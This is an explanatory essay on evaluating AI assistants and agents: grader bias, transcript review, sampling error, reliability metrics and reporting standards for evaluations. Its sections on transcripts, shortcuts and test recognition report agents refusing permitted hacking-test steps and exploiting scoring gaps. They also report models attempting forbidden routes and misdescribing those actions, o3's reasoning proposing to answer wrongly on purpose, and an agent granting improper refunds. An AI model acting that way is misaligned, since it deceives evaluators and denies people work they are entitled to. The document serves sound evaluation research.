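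Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that graders can be biased towards longer answers and sometimes towards answers from models similar to themselves. If the office compared A and B using a grader built on the same model as A, A might have an advantage. Graders also sometimes start doing the task instead of marking it, or report that a passage is present when it isn't. Asking the grader for the relevant lines makes such mistakes easier to catch. A new grading model needs fresh validation, even if the marking guide stays the same.

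A simple automated grader can work better than an elaborate one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated grading methods against experts' marks on four sets of material, including 235 school essays and 48 answers about biology. The simplest method, a single request containing the marking guide and the answer, did best overall. Splitting the guide into weighted criteria and letting a program rewrite the prompt both did worse.

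The simple method's marks were on average 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the experts' marks than those of the study's baseline graders. But the baselines used the same marking guides with smaller models, so the improvement mainly reflects the stronger models. The comparison between the five methods is better evidence for using the simple one. In some cases the simple grader also did as well as people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost, though only three people marked each of the two sets used for that comparison.

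People make errors too, and caseworkers may disagree about whether an explanation is clear enough. For subjective qualities like clarity, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human markers, who ideally can't see the grader's marks. The office could have people mark clarity and use the grader for amounts and deadlines.

### Faults that turn up in transcripts

When an answer is marked wrong, someone has to read the transcript to find out whether the assistant misunderstood the rules, refused to answer or never received the letter. The Network recommends starting with failed runs and odd results, and sorting the faults into categories.

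| Fault | Usual effect on the score | How it might happen at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Too low | The assistant declines to answer a letter that describes violence at home |
| Formatting failure | Too low | The right payment is in a table that the grader doesn't read |
| Flawed test item | Too low | The "correct" answer uses an old payment rate |
| Shortcut | Too high | The assistant finds the caseworker's original reply and copies it |
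| Test recognition | Either | The assistant takes more care because it has noticed signs of a test |

Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the evaluation's purpose. The office should count it, since the claimant would get no draft. An institute measuring what a model can do would want to reword the task and try again.

Dubois and colleagues describe a search for refusals in tests of hacking ability. They ran 40 challenges ten times each, and the results were unexpectedly poor. They read some of the transcripts and found that agents had declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then built a scanner, in this case a language model that looks for a specified behaviour in transcripts, and gave it four categories, from no refusal to persistent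 refusal.

In a check on 400 samples, the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. A researcher on the project supplied the correct labels, and refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so scanners may do worse on subtler behaviour. Reading the results led the team to widen its definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, which is a good reason to read transcripts by hand before trusting a scanner's totals.

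Kirgis and colleagues found larger problems in τ-bench Airline, a test in which agents help simulated airline customers. They examined results from 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine tasks had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. They also measured how often an agent would succeed on all five attempts at a task, and the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the faulty tasks.

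These averages imply that agents passed the faulty tasks five times in a row less than 2% of the time, so half of the test was nearly impossible to pass consistently, however good the agent was. The search started with tasks that almost every agent had failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Still, another team had already found many of the same problems and counted 24 faulty tasks.

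Transcripts also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had roughly equal success rates on the benchmark. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. This difference would matter to a benefits office that let claimants talk directly to its assistant.

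Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests can't replace reading transcripts, because nobody can foresee everything an agent will try during a long task. They found the faulty tasks largely by reading transcripts, so the practice also helps evaluators write better tests.

Others argue that only outcomes matter, which is sometimes right. If the assistant copies an old reply that caseworkers would also have on file for a new letter, the office may be happy with the result. But if the reply is available only because the test uses old letters, the score will be too high. The evaluator has to ask whether the assistant could get its answer the same way in real use, which the final answer alone doesn't show.

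A more practical objection is that scanners are also automated graders and need the same checks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. They also believe that reading a few transcripts closely provides more information than extra runs, though they don't present an experiment comparing the two.

### Shortcuts that score without solving the task

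Hamin and Edelman searched past evaluations by NIST's AI centre for runs in which an agent succeeded by exploiting a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how evaluators had set it up. In the two main types they found, agents either got the answer from somewhere they weren't supposed to look, such as the internet, or satisfied the scoring program without doing the intended task.

On the public benchmarks Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each type of shortcut found accounted for 0.1% to 0.3% of runs. On an internal hacking benchmark, the figure was 4.8%. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

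Random spot checks often miss faults this rare. If a shortcut affects 0.3% of transcripts, someone who reads 100 at random has a 74% chance of missing it. NIST therefore encourages evaluators to consider using AI tools that can search every transcript, and to share how they reviewed the transcripts.

Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the UK institute checked sometimes tried a forbidden route in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to try shortcuts, and AISI thinks training methods probably matter a good deal.

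Asking a model about its actions is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about forbidden actions they had taken, the models described those actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut. AISI combines an automated monitor with manual review and believes that no successful shortcut has inflated its published results. It acknowledges that both methods may become less effective as models improve.

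After finding the shortcuts, the evaluator still has to decide how to score them. METR (2026) faced this decision when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts a run with a shortcut as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to R&D World, METR also tried excluding them, which gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

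Each rule has a drawback. Scoring a shortcut as a failure may understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Scoring it as a success credits the agent for something the test wasn't meant to measure. Leaving out the runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most to this estimate. Closing the loophole and running the tasks again would be better, but an evaluator with a few days before a model's release may not have time.

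### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes detect signs that they are being tested and may then behave differently. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, some error messages displayed a folder name containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues note that researchers discovered this only later. The office could make a similar mistake by naming its files "test letter 1" to "test letter 125".

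The effect can raise or lower a score. An assistant might check its calculations more carefully during a test than in ordinary use, which would make its score too high. It might also do worse on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model included a proposal to answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

Scanners can search a model's reasoning for words such as "test" and "scenario". The Network asks evaluators to report any remarks about being tested with the results and discuss how they might affect validity. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have an established way to measure this.

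A remark about testing also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. The office could run the same letters with and without the obvious clues and compare the drafts. That would show the effect of those clues, but not of any that staff had missed.

### These letters or letters like them

Even with perfect marking and no shortcuts, the score would vary by chance. NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on these letters, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set they represent. How much the score would vary depends on which of the two the office wants to know.

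Chance enters in two ways. The office might have drawn an unusually easy or hard batch of letters, and the assistant might draft the same letter well on one run and badly on the next. For *n* letters with *k* runs each, the variance of the average score is:

variance of the mean = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

*B* is the variance between letters, meaning how much the assistant's chance of success differs from one letter to another. *W* is the average variance within letters, meaning how much the result changes when the assistant drafts the same letter again. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

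Suppose *B* is 0.06 and *W* is 0.03, which fits an assistant with 90% accuracy. With 125 letters and one run each, the variance is 0.06/125 + 0.03/125 = 0.00072, and the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. With five runs each, the variance is 0.06/125 + 0.03/625 = 0.000528, and the standard error is 2.3 points. The office would have to mark five times as many drafts to reduce the standard error by 0.4 points. Even unlimited runs would only bring it down to 2.2 points, because repeating runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from which letters happened to be sampled.

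If the office cares only about these 125 letters, the choice of letters adds no sampling error, so the *B*/*n* term drops out. With five runs, the standard error is then the square root of 0.03/625, or 0.7 points.

| Letters | Runs per letter | Drafts to mark | Standard error for similar letters | Standard error for these letters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 125 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
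| 125 | 5 | 625 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 625 | 1 | 625 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

To predict how the assistant will do on next month's post, the office should mark new letters, if it can get them, rather than repeat old ones. The smaller error, 0.7 points, is right for a narrower question, such as whether a supplier's update has made the assistant worse on the same letters. An evaluator who reports it as the uncertainty about future letters overstates the precision by a factor of more than three.

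### NIST's mixed models

The formula requires values for *B* and *W*, which an evaluator can estimate directly by running each item several times. NIST also proposes a more ambitious method, generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each language model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a correct answer follows:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

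When *a* − *d* is 2.2, the chance of success is 90%, and it falls to 77% for a question one unit harder. "Mixed" means the analysis estimates each model's ability as a fixed quantity but treats the questions as random draws from a larger population. That lets an evaluator estimate how a model would do on questions outside the test.

NIST's *New Report* describes results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond but not on the wider set of similar questions, so a claim that one of them is better at science might be true only of those 198.

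The method also helps evaluators examine the test. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to difficulty for the models. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but results varied more between questions on the task about reading small tables, and more between runs of the same question on the task about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Repeating each question would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

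Statisticians disagree about how many of these methods evaluators need. A 2024 Anthropic paper recommends simple standard errors. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a set of notes for a talk, calls that approach "not wrong statistically" but short-sighted, because generalized linear models have existed for decades and can handle nearly every variation of the problem. When a sample is large enough to separate the effects of model, task and benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues recommend mixed models or hierarchical Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions.

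Both NIST's method and the Bayesian one require more assumptions than an average does, for instance about how difficulty varies across questions. If those assumptions are wrong, the narrower intervals may understate the uncertainty. NIST says its method provides some ways to check these assumptions. For one assistant and 125 letters, the simple standard error is adequate, and anyone at the office can verify it. A mixed model is more worthwhile when an evaluator has many models, languages or kinds of question to compare.

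None of these methods corrects a biased test, such as one made up mainly of easy letters.

### Reliability as well as average accuracy

The variance within letters, *W*, also distinguishes the two assistants in the earlier example that each got 92% of letters right. The first failed on the same letters every time, so its *W* is zero. The second failed on different letters each time. If it had the same 92% chance of getting each letter right, its *B* is zero and its *W* is about 0.07.

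Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a score for outcome consistency. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. With enough runs the score equals 1 − 4*W*, so the first assistant scores 1 and the second about 0.71. With only five runs, the second would average about 0.76, so the measure slightly overstates the consistency of inconsistent systems.

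Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study, which the researchers group under the four concerns they found in other industries' safety standards:

| Property | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps taken and the cost |
| Robustness | They reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats, then compared accuracy with normal conditions |
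| Predictability | They asked the agent how confident it was and compared its answer with the result |
| Safety | A language model searched transcripts for broken rules and rated how serious they were |

They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but serious failure. An assistant that behaves well 99% of the time and leaks a claimant's file the other 1% would still have a high average.

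The published version of the study covers 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, and still finds only a slight improvement in overall reliability. It uses the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Some of the individual findings are more useful to a buyer than the overall score. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be a serious fault in a benefits assistant.

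Newer models were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But their confidence did not always distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better, and some of the latest models were worse at this on GAIA. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and gives 90% confidence for every draft is perfectly calibrated, but caseworkers can't use its confidence to decide which drafts to check.

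Besides covering few benchmarks, the study used only one set of supporting software for each. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so part of the overall score had little room to rise. The slow improvement in that score is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than the poor results on consistency.

Improving a model's accuracy partly ensures its reliability once accuracy is very high, because there are few failures left to vary. An assistant with 99% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. At 90% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information.

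In their comments on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton University ask evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of each task, how they change when the task is reworded, and how serious the failures are. They also warn that faulty answer keys especially distort measures of confidence, because an assistant that is rightly sure of its answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong.

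### What to skip on a small budget

The Network leaves open the question of priorities and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. It does recommend small trial runs before a full one. These can catch a broken grader before anyone pays for thousands of answers.

If a caseworker takes six minutes to mark a draft, marking one draft for each of the 125 letters takes 12.5 hours, and marking five for each takes 62.5. The extra 50 hours would reduce the standard error of the average score only from 2.7 to 2.3 points, which isn't worth the time. But repeated runs also show whether the assistant is consistent, which is why the Princeton researchers want them. The office could roughly estimate consistency by marking four more drafts for each of 25 randomly chosen letters, which would take ten hours.

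At this scale the office can also do without an automated grader, since caseworkers would have to mark many of the drafts anyway to validate the grader. Staff should still read the transcripts of the wrong drafts. The earlier example had 11, few enough to read in a morning, and if three of them turned out to have faulty answer keys, the score would rise from 91.2% to 93.6%. Staff should also read some of the correct drafts' transcripts, because if they look only for reasons to overturn failures, the score can only go up.

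An institute testing a model's hacking ability would divide a small budget differently. Its tasks may take an agent many hours, and a few shortcuts can change the result far more than sampling error does. It has good reason to cut repeated runs before cutting the search for shortcuts, even though its published intervals will be wider.

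## What evaluation reports disclose

After marking the drafts and reading the transcripts, the office has to write a report that someone who wasn't involved can understand, such as the city's auditor or a benefits office in another city. Several groups have proposed lists of what such a report should contain. The lists overlap a good deal, but published reports omit much of what is on them.

### What the benefits office would write down

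Eight kinds of information recur in the proposals, though not every proposal includes all eight. In the office's report they might look like this:

- **Purpose:** On 1 March the head of the office will decide whether caseworkers may use the assistant for first drafts.
- **System version:** The supplier's version number, the company that hosts the model, and the date of the rulebook.
- **Test data:** 125 letters from last year's post, 25 of them in Polish, none of which staff had used for tuning.
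- **Elicitation:** Staff tried 20 prompts on other letters and kept the best one.
- **Scoring:** Two caseworkers checked the entitlement, amount and appeal deadline in each draft. They ignored tone.
- **Uncertainty:** 114 drafts were correct, or 91.2%, with a 95% interval from 86.2% to 96.2%.
- **Limitations:** No letter asked about the benefit that the city introduced in the spring.
- **Funding and control:** The city paid for the test. The supplier lent an engineer for a day and read the report before publication.

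The last item, potential conflicts of interest, is the easiest to leave out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute in the International Network, published by the government department ISED, includes it in the minimum that every evaluator should disclose. Some longer proposals have no field for it. Readers need this information because the same 91.2% score is less convincing if the supplier could have stopped the office from publishing a bad one.

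### Four proposals, two with almost the same name

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25 earlier papers and interviewed 10 experts to find out what context readers need. Their template covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The template refers auditors to more specialised guidance for the technical details of each type of test.

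*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. For sample questions, for example, the minimum is one question with an answer, and full credit also requires saying whether that question is typical.

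The other two proposals are easy to confuse because their names are similar. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all the tests on one model, listing each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers published scores and flags the information missing from each.

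| Proposal | What it covers | Who fills it in | Fields that the other three don't single out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards, from Staufer and colleagues | An audit and the people who carried it out | The auditor | The auditor's pay; changes that would make the result out of date |
| STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues | Each chemical or biological benchmark in a developer's report | The developer or its evaluator | Forecasts of performance in the near future; time allowed for interpreting results before release; disagreements about what they mean |
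| EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues | All the tests on one model | The developer | Types of input and output tested; a list of every language tested |
| Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues | Published scores from many sources | Mostly software | Whether a benchmark is still maintained; the exact part of a benchmark behind each score |

Some of these unusual fields would be useful to almost anyone. If a developer released a model two days after its last test result, readers may doubt that anyone thought hard about the result. The benefits office could list what would trigger a retest in the Audit Cards field on outdated results.

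Which part of a benchmark was used matters because one name can cover several tests. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The score is the model's accuracy on one section of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, so it isn't comparable to another model's score on all of MATH.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could meet their standard, STREAM, with a badly flawed evaluation, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

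### What three AI companies left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available in the spring of 2025. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently. All three then settled any disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They had also helped write STREAM, so they judged the reports by their own view of what matters.

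Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to compare. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. The documentation for individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

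All three companies used a version of the same virology test, in which a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could probably have included what it left out, since at least one competitor did.

The format of the virology test also affected how o3 compared with the older o1. Both scored 59% on OpenAI's version, which asked for a single correct answer, so the new model seemed no better. The test's makers later ran a harder version in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and the makers hadn't yet published their recommended one. But few readers would have guessed that a model could improve without scoring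 higher on the easier format.

Staufer and colleagues scored a wider set of 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, including some by outside evaluators. They gave each report 0 to 2 points for each part of their template. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid, where 17 of the 20 reports scored zero. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as thorough, but a zero means they found nothing on the subject.

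### Missing settings in a database of 100,000 scores

Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They sorted these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, these were the randomness setting and the maximum answer length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

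They also found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so readers seldom have a second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for chance variation, so some of these gaps may be noise, particularly on small tests.

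Developers seemed to document their own tests worst. For 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries included none. But the researchers took their data from leaderboards, contributors and the output of testing programs, so the database might lack a setting that a company had printed in the appendix of a long report.

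The study's figure for benchmarks has the same problem, but worse. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 fields in the researchers' template (10.7%). Many of those fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had a matching entry for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably scored low because it had no entry there, whatever its makers had written about it. The figure is better evidence that the information is hard to gather than that nobody wrote it down. Someone at the benefits office with an afternoon to compare two models would have similar trouble getting the information in either case.

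### Academic papers that don't give the date of the test

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They searched a database of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that qualified and extract details from them. They checked the extraction against 231 papers that they had both labelled by hand. They could also get the full text of 4,766 papers.

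About 72% of the full papers to which the question applied described how the researchers had prompted the model. Other details were much rarer:

- 18.4% gave the date of the test.
- 21.2% of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on.
- 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools stated whether it had any.
- 1.2%, or 36 of 3,052, reported every setting that applied.

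The missing dates made the audit's main result uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in these papers were behind the best ones available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, or almost one generation. But most papers gave no test date, so this figure assumes that each test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was 3.52 points. Papers do seem to test models that are behind the best available, but the size of the gap depends on the test date, which each paper could easily have reported.

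Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. For example, a researcher might test one small model with its reasoning switched off and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A hospital manager who reads only the abstract may then reject a much better product.

The researchers propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items that is still open for comment. Three are compulsory: the exact model version, whether the paper's claims concern the best models or a particular product tier, and whether reasoning was on. The researchers estimate that reporting these three would add about two sentences to most papers, and they want journals to reject papers that omit them. A companion document bases rejection on the model version and the date of the test instead, and the researchers acknowledge that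 they haven't reconciled the two rules. I think the date should be compulsory, as it is in the companion document, because their own result depended so much on dates.

### Whether competing standards are to blame

These studies show that readers often lack the information they need to interpret a score. They don't show that the lack of a single reporting standard is the reason, because none of them compares reports written under one common standard with reports written under several. Deadlines, the effort of writing everything up and a wish to hide weak results could produce the same gaps.

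Staufer and colleagues scored four documents from Google DeepMind on a scale from 0 to 2, and the documents' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. A company can settle on a single format for its own reports without waiting for the rest of the industry, so at least some of this inconsistency must have a cause other than fragmentation between companies.

The virology test is better evidence that a shared checklist would help. Three companies ran versions of the same test but reported different details, so readers couldn't properly compare the results. A shared checklist would have included both human scores and confidence intervals, though the companies could still have left them out.

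Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but note that linking any change to a checklist would take a different kind of study. Reporting may also improve without a checklist. In their sample, the share of papers that reported every relevant setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, before VERSIO-AI could have come into wide use.

### Several checklists for AI in medicine

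Medicine has a longer history of reporting guidelines, but it doesn't have a single one for AI either. It divides them by type of study:

| Guideline | Type of study |
|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for clinical trials |
| CONSORT-AI | Results of clinical trials |
| DECIDE-AI | Early tests of systems that support clinical decisions |
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of diagnosis |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Prediction models that use language models |

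This division makes sense because readers of a trial need to know how the researchers assigned patients to each treatment, while readers of a diagnostic study need to know how the researchers established which patients had the disease. A checklist that covered both in detail would include many questions that didn't apply to a given study. TRIPOD-LLM alone has 19 main items and 50 sub-items.

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these guidelines fits the most common kind of paper in their audit, in which researchers test an existing chatbot on some task, such as a set of exam questions. They would prefer the committees behind the medical guidelines to add a few items on model settings, and VERSIO-AI to be used only for papers that no other guideline covers.

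Even in leading journals, papers follow reporting checklists unevenly. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025), which checked 159 medical papers against MI-CLEAR-LLM, another checklist for studies of language models. The papers appeared between November 2022 and June 2024 in journals ranked in the top tenth of their fields.

| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
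| Model version | 96.9% |
| Date to which the training data extended | 54.1% |
| Date of the test | 50.9% |
| Exact prompt | 49.1% |
| How the researchers dealt with randomness | 15.1% |
| Whether the model could search the web | 6.3% |

Nearly every paper named the model, but only about half gave the prompt, which is needed to repeat the test. Papers were least likely to report whether the model had web access, although a test measures something different when the model can look up the answers.

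These figures measure how closely the papers matched a checklist, not whether checklists have improved medical reports. Comparing medicine with coding, a field with fewer established guidelines, doesn't settle that question either. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, 28% of medical papers gave the date of the test, against 5% of coding papers, but only 1.3% of medical papers reported every relevant setting, against 2.4% of coding papers. The two fields also differ in many other ways, including how dangerous a mistake can be.

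McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the general guideline for trials, as a reporting standard that benefited its field, but they don't measure the benefit. Measuring it would require a comparison over time. Suppose some journals adopt a checklist, and the share of their papers that include the exact prompt rises from 49% to 70%. If the share rises from 49% to 65% in journals without the checklist, the checklist may have added only five points. If the journals that adopted it already had stricter editors, the editors could account for some or all of those five points.

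### Fixed fields or a flexible template

Members of the International Network disagreed about how flexible a report template should be. The main argument for fixed fields is that they make reports easier to compare. If every supplier had to fill in the same form, the benefits office could see at once that one company had tested 1,000 letters and the other 40. The office would also notice missing information more easily, because the field for it would be blank.

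But a fixed field may not fit every test, and an unfilled field can be hard to interpret. Dhar and colleagues filled in example cards from published information. Their card for a small Qwen3 model lists 11 benchmarks but gives the metric for six of them as "N.A". The sections on safety tests and outside risk assessments also contain only "N.A". Readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the safety tests, ran them without publishing the results, or thought them irrelevant to such a model.

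ISED warns that rigid formats can also encourage gaming or hold back new methods. A developer that has to provide a human score could meet the requirement by recruiting a few people with little relevant training, reporting their low average, and claiming that its model beats humans.

McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent this kind of superficial compliance by asking for concrete facts. They ask about the question-writers' experience and whether someone independently reviewed the answers, rather than how the developer made the test. They had five people use a late draft to score two recent reports, then clarified the wording. Because the questions are so specific, the first version covers only benchmarks, and they warn that meeting it isn't enough for red teaming or for studies of how much AI helps people.

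Reuel and colleagues took the opposite approach and do not require every field of an Evaluation Card to be filled in. The tool gives no grades or pass marks, but it displays what is missing, in technical detail for researchers and in plain sentences for everyone else. This makes it easy to include any published score, however poorly documented. But a developer who leaves a field blank risks only looking careless, which may not worry a company whose competitors do the same.

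The best compromise is probably a short compulsory core with further sections for particular types of test. VERSIO-AI already works roughly like this, with three compulsory items and ten others that authors include where they apply. For the benefits office, the core might be the eight items in its report. A section for tests of drafting systems could cover how often caseworkers disagreed about a mark, and one for hacking tests could cover which tools the agent had. The problem with "N.A" is easier to solve, by making authors choose between "not done", "not applicable", "not recorded" and "withheld".

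### Who benefits when an evaluator withholds information

ISED argues that evaluators should be as open as they can by default, except with datasets that contain dangerous content, findings that would help someone attack a model, and test items that could end up in training data. The right amount of detail also depends on the audience. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the public can learn that they succeeded, a trusted government institute can learn how, and the developer may need the exact prompts to fix the problem. When evaluators can't publish a dataset, ISED wants them to explain how they made and checked it, perhaps with some invented examples.

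Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which reflects preliminary thinking among member companies that build the most advanced models, proposes a similar division with a different default. It sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers: public, for trusted experts only, and private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. An evaluator therefore needs a reason to release a detail, whereas under ISED's default it needs a reason to withhold one. The two defaults would often lead to the same result for a recipe for a toxin, but not for a detail whose danger nobody has assessed.

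The main objection to both is that whoever withholds the information often benefits from it. Keeping questions private may protect the public, but it also protects the developer from critics who might find the questions too easy. Staufer and colleagues note that developers have a vested interest in good results and can mislead readers by reporting selectively. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

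Evaluators also have an interest in keeping questions private, because it spares them embarrassment if the answer key contains mistakes that outsiders would find. ISED suggests that members of the International Network are well placed to hold private test sets, which would give Canada's own institute a larger role. That doesn't make it a bad idea, since somebody has to hold the test sets and a government institute has less reason than a developer to want a high score.

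Security concerns can't explain everything that developers leave out. Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three reports, although STREAM accepts one with the sensitive parts blacked out, and OpenAI had published such an example before. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons so generally that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan. None of the reports stated concretely what result would have changed the company's conclusion about risk, though it's hard to see how publishing that would help someone build a weapon.

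STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes that a developer show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. How much this reassures readers depends on what the statement covers. A statement that the body had received the 33 questions would tell readers almost nothing. It would be far more useful to report that the body had read all 33 and found three with wrong answers, though a developer might be reluctant to print that. STREAM also allows companies to keep proprietary methods private, so the details the body checks may include commercial secrets as well as dangerous information.

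Readers also need a reason to trust the organization making the statement. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that has tested several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, publishes the principles it follows in every assessment. These principles build on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, and outsiders can check SecureBio's conduct against them.

The benefits office can publish two invented letters instead of its claimants' real ones, with the assistant's drafts and the caseworkers' marks, and state that the city's auditor has checked the real letters. It should also record who asked for each omission. If the supplier asks to leave its privacy filter's settings out of the report, readers should know that the request came from the company whose product was being evaluated.
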